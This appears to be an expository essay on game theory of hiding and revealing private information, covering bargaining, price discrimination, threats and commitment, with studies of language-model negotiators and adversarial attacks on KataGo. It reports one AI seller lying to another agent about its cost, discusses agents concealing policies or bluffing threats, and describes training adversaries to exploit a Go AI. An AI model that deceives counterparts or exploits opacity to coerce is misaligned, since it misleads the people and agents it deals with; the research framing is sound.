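An agent that can prove facts about itself is in the same position as the defender and her adviser together. To hide its type, it may have to give up the means of proof or never learn its type at all, and the rival has to be able to see that it has done so. People seem to understand this. In the experiment described in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired participants saw two possible games, and each chose whether to find out, for free, which one they were about to play. Each learned the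 other's choice before the game began. Some declined the information, recognising that this could make the other player more cooperative.

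## Private reservation values in bargaining

A party's reservation value is the worst price it would accept. In the bicycle sale, it is $50 for the seller and $80 for the buyer. This value is part of an agent's type, just as the harbour was part of the smuggler's. But both sides can gain from a sale, so it is not a zero-sum game, and secrecy can prevent a deal that would have suited them both. An agent that hides its reservation value may therefore protect its share of the gains while reducing the total.

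### One offer and one secret

Suppose a seller has a spare concert ticket that is worthless to her. She names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The ticket is worth v to him. He knows v, but she knows only that v is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

At a price of p, the buyer buys with probability 1 − p, so the seller expects to earn p(1 − p). Her best price is 1/2, which earns her 1/4 on average. A buyer whose value v is above 1/2 gains v − 1/2, which comes to 1/8 averaged over all buyers. When v is below 1/2 there is no sale, even though any price between 0 and v would have benefited both. The gains lost from these missed sales also average 1/8 over all buyers.

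If the seller can see the buyer's value v, she charges v. Every sale then goes through and the total gain rises from 3/8 to 1/2, but she takes all of it. The buyer's gain falls from 1/8 to zero, so he refuses to reveal v even though doing so would prevent the lost sales.

Disclosing v, the ticket's value to the buyer, harms him because the seller makes the offer. If he made the only offer, he would offer her next to nothing whatever the ticket was worth to him, and she would gain nothing from knowing v. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) considers a version in which chance decides who makes the offer. The buyer's disclosure then matters only if the seller is chosen.

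### Proving a little

The buyer can do better if he can prove something about v without proving its exact value. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) uses the same example to compare two kinds of proof.

With the first kind, the buyer either proves his exact value or says nothing. Having this option never helps him. Let p be the price the seller charges buyers who say nothing. Anyone with a value above p will say nothing, because the seller would charge him his full value if he proved it. If p were below 1/2, the seller could earn more from the silent buyers by raising it to 1/2, the price she would charge if nobody could prove anything. So silent buyers never pay less than 1/2, and buyers who prove their value pay all of it. The buyer may even gain nothing, if the seller treats silence as a sign that v is 1. A complete copy of a buyer's agent,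 including its instructions, is this kind of proof.

The second kind of proof gives a range. Suppose buyers can prove only that their value is below 1/2. Those who can will do so, since they would otherwise face a price of 1/2 and refuse it. Their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, so the seller's best price for them is 1/4. She still charges the others 1/2, and they all buy. She expects 1/4 from the upper group and 1/16 from the lower, or 5/16 in total. The buyer expects a gain of 5/32, up from 4/32. Both sides do better because buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 now buy.

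Buyers with values below 1/4 still don't buy, so the same step can be repeated. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman let each buyer prove which of the ranges 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on contains his value. The seller's best price is always the bottom of the range, so everyone buys. No buyer is charged a higher price than he would be if nobody could prove anything, and nearly all buyers with values below 1/2 are better off. When values are spread evenly, no other way of proving ranges gives the buyer a higher average gain.

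| What the seller learns | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Whether v is below 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/32 | 1/32 |
| Which of the halving ranges v is in | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| v exactly | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In many markets, partial disclosure breaks down because the members of each group who would gain most from being identified prove exactly who they are. That doesn't happen here, because a buyer who proves exactly how much he values the good has to pay that full amount.

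### How much a buyer could gain

In 2015 Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris worked out every division of the gains that a seller's information about buyers could produce. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, corrects one of their supporting claims and restates the main result, which stands. Some way of sorting buyers into groups gives buyers u and the seller π if and only if

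u ≥ 0, π ≥ π\*, and u + π ≤ w\*,

where π\* is what the seller earns from a single price and w\* is the total gain if every worthwhile sale happens. For the ticket, π\* is 1/4 and w\* is 1/2. The seller can't do worse than 1/4, because she can always ignore the groups. The buyer could get as much as 1/4, which is twice what he gets by hiding his value completely.

For example, suppose six people want a product that costs nothing to make. Two would pay up to $1 and four would pay up to $2. The seller's best single price is $2, which earns her $8 and leaves the buyers with no gain. Suppose a platform that knows everyone's limit puts both $1 buyers in a group with two of the $2 buyers, and the other two $2 buyers in a second group. It tells the seller only who is in which group. She earns $4 from the mixed group whether she charges $1 or $2 there. If she charges the mixed group $1 and the second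 group $2, all six people buy, she still earns $8 in total, and the two $2 buyers in the mixed group gain $1 each. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) describes the general method, which is to build groups that leave the seller indifferent between several prices. Buyers gain as much as they can if she then picks the lowest of those prices in each group, and nothing if she picks the highest.

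The six buyers couldn't arrange this by themselves, because the two $2 buyers in the second group would rather be in the mixed one. If they could join it, the seller would go back to charging $2. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that this problem largely disappears when there are many possible values, none of them too common, and buyers can prove that their value belongs to any set that contains it. A set might consist of a few narrow bands, some low and some high. If the sets don't overlap, each buyer has only one group to join. The seller treats any other proof as coming from the highest value that could have produced it, so no buyer gains by offering one. Buyers can come as close as they like to any division that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found to be possible, including the one in which they get 1/4.

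The same game has other equilibria, however, including one where the seller takes everything. Which one the parties reach depends on what the seller infers from each proof and whether buyers can coordinate on the groups, so the tools for partial proof don't determine it.

Buyers might gain more or less if their values were not spread evenly. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, finds the maximum average gain across all possible spreads. If no value is above 1, buyers' average gain can't exceed 1/e, or about 0.37, however the seller's information sorts them.

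### More than one seller

All-or-nothing proof can help a buyer who has a choice of sellers. In an example adapted from Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, two shops stand at opposite ends of a two-mile street. Their goods cost them nothing, and each mile a customer walks costs her $1. If neither shop knows where she lives, both charge $2.

Suppose a customer lives within half a mile of one shop. She proves her address only to the far shop, which cuts its price to zero to win her business. The near shop sees no proof, correctly concludes that she lives close by, and charges $1, the most profitable price given her cheap alternative. A customer nearer the middle of the street proves her address to both shops and pays less than $1. Every customer pays less than she would if the shops knew nothing, because she can show one shop that she is hard to win over while hiding this from the other. An agent that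 had to publish its information to everyone would lose this advantage.

### When both limits are secret

In most haggling, each side has a limit it wants to hide. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple bargaining procedure, the double auction. The seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both parties write down a price at the same time. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise there is no deal.

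Each side has a reason to exaggerate. A lower bid improves the price if the deal goes through, at the risk of losing the deal. There is an equilibrium in which

bid = (2/3)v + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)c + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v is at least c + 1/4, so every deal worth less than 1/4 fails. These make up 7/16 of the deals worth making, but because they are the smallest ones, the parties' combined expected gain is still 9/64, or 84% of the 1/6 available. If each party knew the other's limit and both were bound to split the difference, each would gain 1/12 on average instead of 9/128.

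Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can save all of the small deals. The theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose limits are private and independent. Each limit can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a deal is possible. The parties care only about their average gain in money, either may walk away, and nobody outside the deal adds money to it. Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

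In the proof, buyers and sellers have good reason to hide their limits and must be paid not to, but their deals don't produce enough money to pay both. Suppose the limits are evenly spread, as before, and some procedure completes every worthwhile deal. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount ε could act as if his value were v. He would get the same terms and gain an extra ε each time he bought, or vε on average, so the procedure must leave him at least that much better off than the buyer with value v. Adding up these steps from 0 gives a buyer with value v at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but their deals produce only 1/6, so the rest would have to come from outside.

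If the seller's cost were public, only the buyer would need paying, and the gains of 1/6 would be just enough. He could offer her a price equal to her cost. Revealing one side's limit can therefore save every deal, but the side whose limit stays hidden has to receive all the gains. This rule doesn't apply when the ticket buyer can prove that his value lies within a range, because a buyer with a higher value can't produce the same proof and so can't imitate him.

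Ohio State University's lecture notes on the theorem explain how to calculate the highest total gain any procedure could achieve, which can then be used to test a bargaining game. When reservation values are evenly spread, that maximum is 9/64, and the double auction achieves it.

The theorem's conclusion can weaken or fail when its assumptions do not hold. If both agents in the bicycle sale knew for certain that the seller would accept $50 and the buyer would pay $80, a fixed price of $65 would always work, and neither would have to reveal anything more. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. An earlier version of the paper cites several results showing that the waste tends to vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

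### From theory to language models

Real bargainers don't always behave as these models assume. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes experiments in which two players could truthfully reveal private information before two rounds of negotiation. Programs that followed an equilibrium strategy did worse than people, mainly because their final offers were so selfish that people rejected them. A program that had learned from data how people respond revealed its information gradually and did better than both.

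Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how language models bargain when they know more or less about each other's limits. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages, of which the last could only accept or reject. Both knew that costs and values were drawn evenly from 20 to 100. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and gave no reward for fairness. In the main tests, ten models each bargained with a copy of themselves over 15 pairs of limits, with each side starting once, under four conditions:

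- Hidden: each agent knows only its own limit.
- Coarse: a verifier also confirms that some price would profit both sides.
- Full: both agents see both limits.
- One-sided: one agent sees both limits, and the other isn't told this.

In theory, the verifier's message should make no difference to a party that can make only one offer, because it rules out only rivals who would have rejected any offer worth making. Full disclosure should greatly help the agent that speaks first. That agent also makes the last offer, whether there are two messages or six, so it can hold out until then and demand almost everything.

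The next table compares these predictions with the seller's average share of the gains in completed deals. The predictions for the coarse condition assume that the limits are drawn at random, but the researchers chose equal numbers of deals with small, medium and large gains, so the comparison is rough.

| Condition | Seller's share, seller starts | Seller's share, buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, two messages: theory | 69% | 31% |
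| Coarse, two messages: GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Full, any length: theory | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Full, two messages: GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| Full, six messages: GPT-5.1 | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Full, six messages: Grok 4.7 | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With a single offer, GPT-5.1 came very close to the theoretical outcome. With more messages, most models moved away from it and towards an even split. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1, for an equal division. Under full disclosure, going from two messages to six raised GPT-6 Sol's average score in completed deals from 0.06 to 0.83 (roughly a 70–30 split) and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 stayed much nearer to the theoretical outcome.

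Full disclosure often led to more deals on less equal terms. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% under the coarse condition to 93.3% under full disclosure, but its score in completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. When failed negotiations counted as zero, full disclosure raised the six-message average score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

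Secrecy did the most damage when there was little to gain, as one would expect from the double auction. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the possible gains were small, full disclosure raised the average score of each of the six pairings by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the gains were large, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points.

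The one-sided condition supports the point about who makes the offer. In two-message negotiations that the seller started, sellers who alone saw both limits earned more than under the coarse condition in all ten models. When the buyer started, sellers with the same knowledge earned no more than under the coarse condition in nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed agent in the one-sided condition also lacked the verifier's message.

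Bargainers who keep their limits private can lie about them, and a lie can prevent a deal. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller wrote in its private notes that accepting would bring a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded in its notes that the cost was probably a little above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected that too, and both got nothing. This is a single example, and the researchers don't treat it as proof that the seller intended to deceive.

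Full disclosure did the most harm in double auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models when agents saw everyone's exact values and costs, compared with the coarse condition, where they saw only how these ranked. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the sellers asked for more and most of the buyers offered less, so their prices failed to meet. When both limits are known, any price between them can be an equilibrium, and agents that submit prices simultaneously have no way to agree on one. Disclosure removed the uncertainty that makes deals fail in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, but it created this coordination problem.

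A mediator may use exact values more safely than the negotiators can. In a separate experiment, two agents swapped two kinds of goods. All four models tested achieved higher total gains when the negotiators knew only each other's order of preference than when they knew the exact values. When a third copy of the model received the exact values and proposed a trade for both to accept or reject, the results were close to the maximum. But this mediator received the true values. In a real market the parties would have to report their own, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to mediators.

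Erdogan and colleagues caution that these were controlled games with known payoffs, in markets chosen for particular features. Their error margins reflect differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

### Do models keep their secrets?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied a more complicated deal, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether it expected high or low demand, which determined how much it could afford to pay. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves in 2,160 negotiations of up to ten rounds, the core of a larger set of 9,840. Most of the models were at least a generation older than those in the other study.

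The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible gains. A profitable deal always existed, so every failure to agree was a mistake. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Some of the weaker models also accepted terms worse than their own side's limit. One side lost money in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals, but in none of the three strongest models' deals.

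Buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91% when it played itself, and kept only 27% as a seller against the best models from the other two companies. A rival that knows which model an agent runs on can therefore infer something about how hard it will bargain.

Both agents knew how much each of them lost by waiting another round. In equilibrium, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets 13% of the gains, and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller gets 91%. The models' buyers got 40% and 71%. Both results are closer to an even split than the equilibrium is, as in the longer negotiations of the other study. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when an agent can hide its impatience.

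Buyers often revealed their private information. Liang and Xu had another language model label each message that a buyer sent. In the average negotiation, 48% of a high-demand buyer's messages truthfully revealed its type, directly or by implication, although such a buyer has the most to gain from appearing to have low demand. Another 48% avoided the subject, and only 4% pretended that demand was low. Liang and Xu regard their labels for deceptive tactics as exploratory because no human checked them. According to the theory, buyers should pretend more often when they are the impatient side, because a seller who knows their type can then extract more from them. But they pretended less often, according to a separate set of labels that also took the models' private reasoning into account.

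It is less clear that talking hurt the buyers. High-demand buyers kept 56% of the gains, compared with 51% for low-demand buyers. When buyers made the opening offer, they also revealed their type through the quantity they asked for, about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Buyers also reveal their type this way in equilibrium. Liang and Xu then repeated the 2,160 negotiations, allowing agents to exchange only numbers. Agreement fell slightly, to 96.4%, and the buyers' average share hardly changed. Two of OpenAI's models did better as buyers when they couldn't talk, two of Google's did worse, and the other five showed no detectable difference.

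## Threats, commitments and the advantage of not being able to read or be read

An agent that hides its limit when bargaining stops a rival from demanding everything up to that limit. Hiding can also protect the agent from threats, because the rival can't tell which ones the agent would give in to. When the rival can commit itself in advance, the agent may also gain from refusing to read the rival, but only if the rival knows about the refusal.

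### Chicken with a blindfold

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race, each hoping the other will swerve. Each pair of payoffs lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If neither can see what the other has decided, one swerving and the other going straight is an equilibrium, but they have no way to know who should swerve. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each randomizes, swerving with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Each expects a payoff of about 2.67 from either choice, since (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 2) and 2/3 × 4 both equal 8/3.

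Suppose the second driver can see the first, and she knows it. She locks her steering wheel. His best reply is to swerve, so she gets 4 and he gets 2, which is 0.67 less than he would average if he couldn't see her. He would do better to put on a blindfold, provided she sees him do it, because locking her wheel would then not influence his choice. As with the chip makers, the harm comes from her knowing that he can look. If he could peek without her knowing, he would go straight whenever she swerved and average 3.33.

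| Who can see a locked wheel | First driver gets | Second driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Only the second driver | 4 | 2 |
| Only the first driver | 2 | 4 |

In a commitment game, an agent is in the best position when its rival can see its commitment but it can't see its rival's. A program that spends resources simulating its rival can lose for the same reason as a driver in a game of chicken who can see the other driver. Once it knows that its rival won't yield, its best response is to yield.

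Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, makes the same point about messages. A party that can't receive them may have the advantage if the other side knows this, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it from making its own. However, the blindfold brings back the crashes, so the drivers' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.33. And if the first driver doesn't notice the blindfold, she may lock her wheel and meet a driver who doesn't know he should swerve.

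### What a threat needs

Some threats only describe what the speaker would do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked, while others commit the speaker to something it would rather not do. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats of the second kind are inherently implausible, because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational. The threatener therefore has to bind itself to act and make sure the target knows.

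The target of a threat can escape it in several ways, which Schelling (1960) illustrates with examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threatener first has to find someone who cares. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the man's sister pleads for him. Her plea reveals what she values and gives Angelo something to threaten. The target must also receive the threat and understand it. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact, and threats often fail to control small children.

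A threat also works only if the target can comply, so being visibly unable to comply can protect the target. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff, because no threat can make them open it. With a secret ballot, voters can comply but can't prove it, so nobody gains by threatening them. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, someone could threaten them into doing so.

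These defences work only if the threatener can see them before it commits itself. After that, being unreachable just ensures that both sides suffer. An agent that ignores all messages also misses useful warnings, including those in which a rival simply describes what it would do anyway.

### An agent that shows when it would yield

A rival that can read an agent's policy can tell which threats would work. Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent deals with a flour supplier's agent, which can bind itself to delay a delivery unless the bakery pays a surcharge. The delay would cost the bakery $500 and the supplier $100. If the bakery's policy is to pay any surcharge up to $400, a supplier that reads the policy will demand $400 and get it.

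If the supplier can't read the bakery's policy and the bakery pays with probability y, demanding $400 earns the supplier 400y − 100(1 − y) on average, which is positive only when y is above 1/5. If fewer than one in five such bakeries would pay, the supplier leaves them all alone, and the ones that would have paid are safe because the supplier can't tell them from the others. If more than one in five would pay, the supplier threatens them all and delays deliveries to those that refuse. A bakery that always refuses would then be better off if the supplier could read its policy.

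A bakery can also safely publish a policy of giving in occasionally. If it pays any surcharge up to $400 one time in six, a supplier that demands $400 loses about $17 on average, and one that demands less loses more. The bakery must hide each random choice until the supplier has committed itself. It must also be unable to change its policy, because once the supplier has bound itself to the delay, paying $400 is cheaper for the bakery than losing $500.

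Clifton's research agenda, in a version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes a defence that requires some transparency. The target adopts a surrogate goal, something it doesn't really value but will act to protect as if it did. If this goal is slightly easier to threaten than the target's real goals, a rational threatener will threaten it instead, and the target loses nothing it values if the threat is carried out. But the threatener has to believe in the surrogate goal. The agenda suggests that the target could prove it has this goal, while hiding how it would respond to a threat, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others.

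### What an unreadable agent gives up

If the bakery that always refuses is opaque, others have little reason to believe its announcement that it will never pay, because a bakery that would pay at once could announce the same thing. The same is true of any deterrent threat or promise backed only by the agent's word.

Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but without this right a company couldn't make a binding promise, and few would lend to it or sign a contract with it. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but both men lose because the prisoner can't make a believable promise to stay silent.

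Being readable can also get a negotiator a better price. Schelling notes that a negotiator gains strength from instructions that the other side can see and that nobody can change in time. Suppose the bicycle buyer, who would pay up to $80, tells his agent to pay no more than $55, lets the seller's agent read this instruction, and makes himself unreachable until the sale closes. The seller's agent must take $55 or lose the sale, and it accepts because its minimum is $50. The buyer reveals his agent's policy but hides his own reservation value, though revealing that value wouldn't hurt him if the instruction really was unchangeable. If the seller's agent could reach him, the instruction would give him little advantage.

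### When the view is slightly blurred

A rival rarely sees a commitment perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a little noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

In the chip maker example, suppose the first firm makes either 4 or 6 million chips, and the second gets a report of this decision that is wrong 1% of the time. With a perfect report, the first firm earns $18 million by making 6 million. But if the second firm is certain that the first will make 6 million, it will dismiss a report of 4 million as an error and still cut back to 3 million. The first firm could then earn $20 million by secretly making 4 million, so the second can't be certain of this. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to make 4 million, as they would without a report, which earns the first firm $16 million.

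Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on considering only pure strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the chip example, the first firm makes 6 million chips 99% of the time and 4 million otherwise. A report of 4 million is then as likely to be true as false, so the second firm has reason to take it seriously. It responds by making 4 million chips about 51% of the time and 3 million otherwise, which is just enough to stop the first firm from choosing 4 million more often. The first firm earns $17.97 million, almost as much as with perfect observation.

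Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend this reassuring result to games with more players. In almost all of them, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when noise is added. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

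The effort needed to observe a rival may matter more than noise. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if the second player must give up even a small amount of payoff to see the first player's action, the payoffs are the same as if it couldn't look. A second player that is sure what it would see won't check, and a first player that nobody checks has no reason to keep its commitment. An agent that would have to spend effort analysing a rival's code may therefore be partly protected from the rival's commitments, as if it couldn't read the code. But this result has exceptions too. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player choose how much payoff to give up for a more precise view, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

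In Chicken, noise doesn't remove the outcome in which one driver goes straight and her rival swerves, because that is already an equilibrium when neither can see what the other does. But noise does allow the opposite outcome, in which she swerves because her rival is so sure she will that he would dismiss a glimpse of her locked wheel as a mistake.

### Keeping a rival guessing

An agent may also try to benefit from doubt about its strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a big power. They find that ambiguity substitutes for weapons, so the small power has less incentive to acquire them.

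Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attacker gains 1 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 3 by attacking an armed one. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is below 1/4. If inspectors can see everything, only armed states are safe, so every state has a reason to arm. If states keep inspectors out and at least 1/4 of them are armed, the unarmed ones are safe too, because the attacker can't tell them apart from the armed ones.

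But hidden information can lead to harmful mistakes. According to an earlier summary of the work by Baliga and Sjostrom, ambiguity may also hurt the small country, because it doesn't always prevent an attack. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that he had worried about looking weak to Iran. The United States invaded in 2003, citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

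Doubt about what an agent will decide is less useful. Schelling argues that if a country says it may or may not retaliate, and retaliating would clearly hurt it, its enemy will think it is bluffing. His alternative is a threat that leaves something to chance. A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" isn't believable, but one who starts rocking the boat is, because the boat might tip over whether or not he wants it to.

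Suppose two sides are arguing over something worth 30 to each, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each. A threat of certain disaster is hard to believe, but a 5% risk of it is an average loss of 50 for each side, which is still more than the prize is worth, so the target should give way. The purest form of Schelling's threat is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Its owner can't switch it off until the other side complies. The enemy must be able to see how the box works and what the odds are, while nobody can predict the next spin. The threat therefore needs a transparent policy and an unpredictable action, as with the bakery's published odds.

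Pretending to be irrational is another way to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might pretend to underestimate the harm to itself, or to want revenge however much it would suffer, though Schelling suspects that this comes most easily to people who really are vengeful. His evidence is anecdotal and includes second-hand accounts of patients in mental hospitals.

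There is better evidence that people will accept losses to punish others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda, people typically refuse unfair offers, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat. Feigned irrationality has a less encouraging record. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put US nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm Soviet leaders into helping to end the Vietnam War, but they didn't change their policy. The political scientist Roseanne McManus reported in 2021 that a reputation for madness tends to weaken a leader's ability to deter challenges, although it can help in a crisis under some conditions. Her study concerned reputations, whether or not the madness was real.

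An agent that only pretends it would retaliate whatever the consequences has to hide its policy, because a rival that could read it would know the agent was bluffing, but an agent that really would retaliate wants rivals to read its policy.

### Races to commit first

If the first of two rivals to make a visible commitment wins, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems could be drawn into such a race if they choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment it learns about if giving in is better than fighting. It therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what its rivals have done, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand.

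Schelling describes bargainers who make binding offers by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, the sale fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but a rival that saw this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

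Chicken shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each driver has one chance to lock the wheel, before seeing whether the other has done so. A driver who doesn't lock it then sees the other's wheel and decides what to do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks with probability 0.4. They crash one time in five and have an average payoff of 2.4 each, less than the 2.67 they would get if neither could see the other. If a locked wheel were visible at once, and each driver were equally likely to act first, they would never crash and would average 3 each.

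Clifton notes that transparency can either prevent or encourage threats. A country that watches another closely may spot a doomsday device before it is finished, but the device is worth building only because the rival can see it. The agenda suggests making more careful commitments that carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a specified compromise. In Chicken, each driver could commit to going straight unless the other agrees that both will swerve. If both drivers do this, they both swerve and each gets 3. Programs that read each other's code can make such conditional commitments directly, but they can still clash if they use different standards for a fair compromise.

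## Hiding weights and code from rivals

A rival has to learn about an agent before it can exploit the agent's habits or work out which threats would succeed. It can at least watch the agent play. It learns more if it can query a copy of the agent, choosing inputs and seeing how the copy responds. A rival that has the weights can also examine the calculations behind each response.

| Rival's access | Can it estimate the policy? | Can it search offline for situations the agent handles badly? | Can it reproduce the random draws? |
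|---|---|---|---|
| Watching play | Roughly, for situations that come up | Only on a model it builds itself | No, unless they follow a pattern |
| Querying a copy | Yes, for any input it tries | Yes | Only if the copy contains the seed |
| Holding the weights | Yes, often with exact probabilities | Yes, and usually faster | Only if it also has the seed |

A rival with an agent's program but not its random draws can run what Kovařík and colleagues call a mixed-strategy simulation. With both, it can run a pure-strategy simulation.

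### Watching play

An observer can detect a large bias in a player's choices much sooner than a small one. If a player in matching pennies chooses heads 60% of the time, an observer's estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 rounds, which is accurate enough to reveal the bias. Detecting a player who chooses heads 51% of the time takes about 10,000 rounds, and that bias costs the player only 2 cents a round.

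Programs that learn from watching show the same pattern. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker program that adapts to its opponents based on the hands it has seen. It gained against 8 of 12 types of opponent, with its largest gain, 0.82 big blinds a hand, coming against a wildly aggressive one. It lost about 0.05 big blinds a hand against near-equilibrium play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports large gains against flawed opponents in two small versions of poker, and competitive results against equilibrium strategies. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, the language-model player in *SAGE* (2026) profited steadily from an opponent that always matched its bid to the prize.

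An observer learns little about situations that never arise. With a copy, a rival can create those situations itself.

### Querying a copy of KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which enthusiasts and professionals had used since 2019. These adversaries could have KataGo's network evaluate any position, but they had no access to its weights. They practised against copies of KataGo that didn't change in response.

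The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Researchers then trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo, a Go program. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo searching about 4,000 steps per move, a setting well above human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, yet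 human amateurs can beat the adversary. It had learned to exploit one gap in KataGo's play, which years of ordinary use had apparently not exposed.

The adversary did much worse against strong programs it had no access to during training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the same trap himself. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, he beat a top KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. The method also worked on FineArt and Golaxy, whose code isn't public. Hiding a program may therefore offer little protection if a rival can study a similar one.

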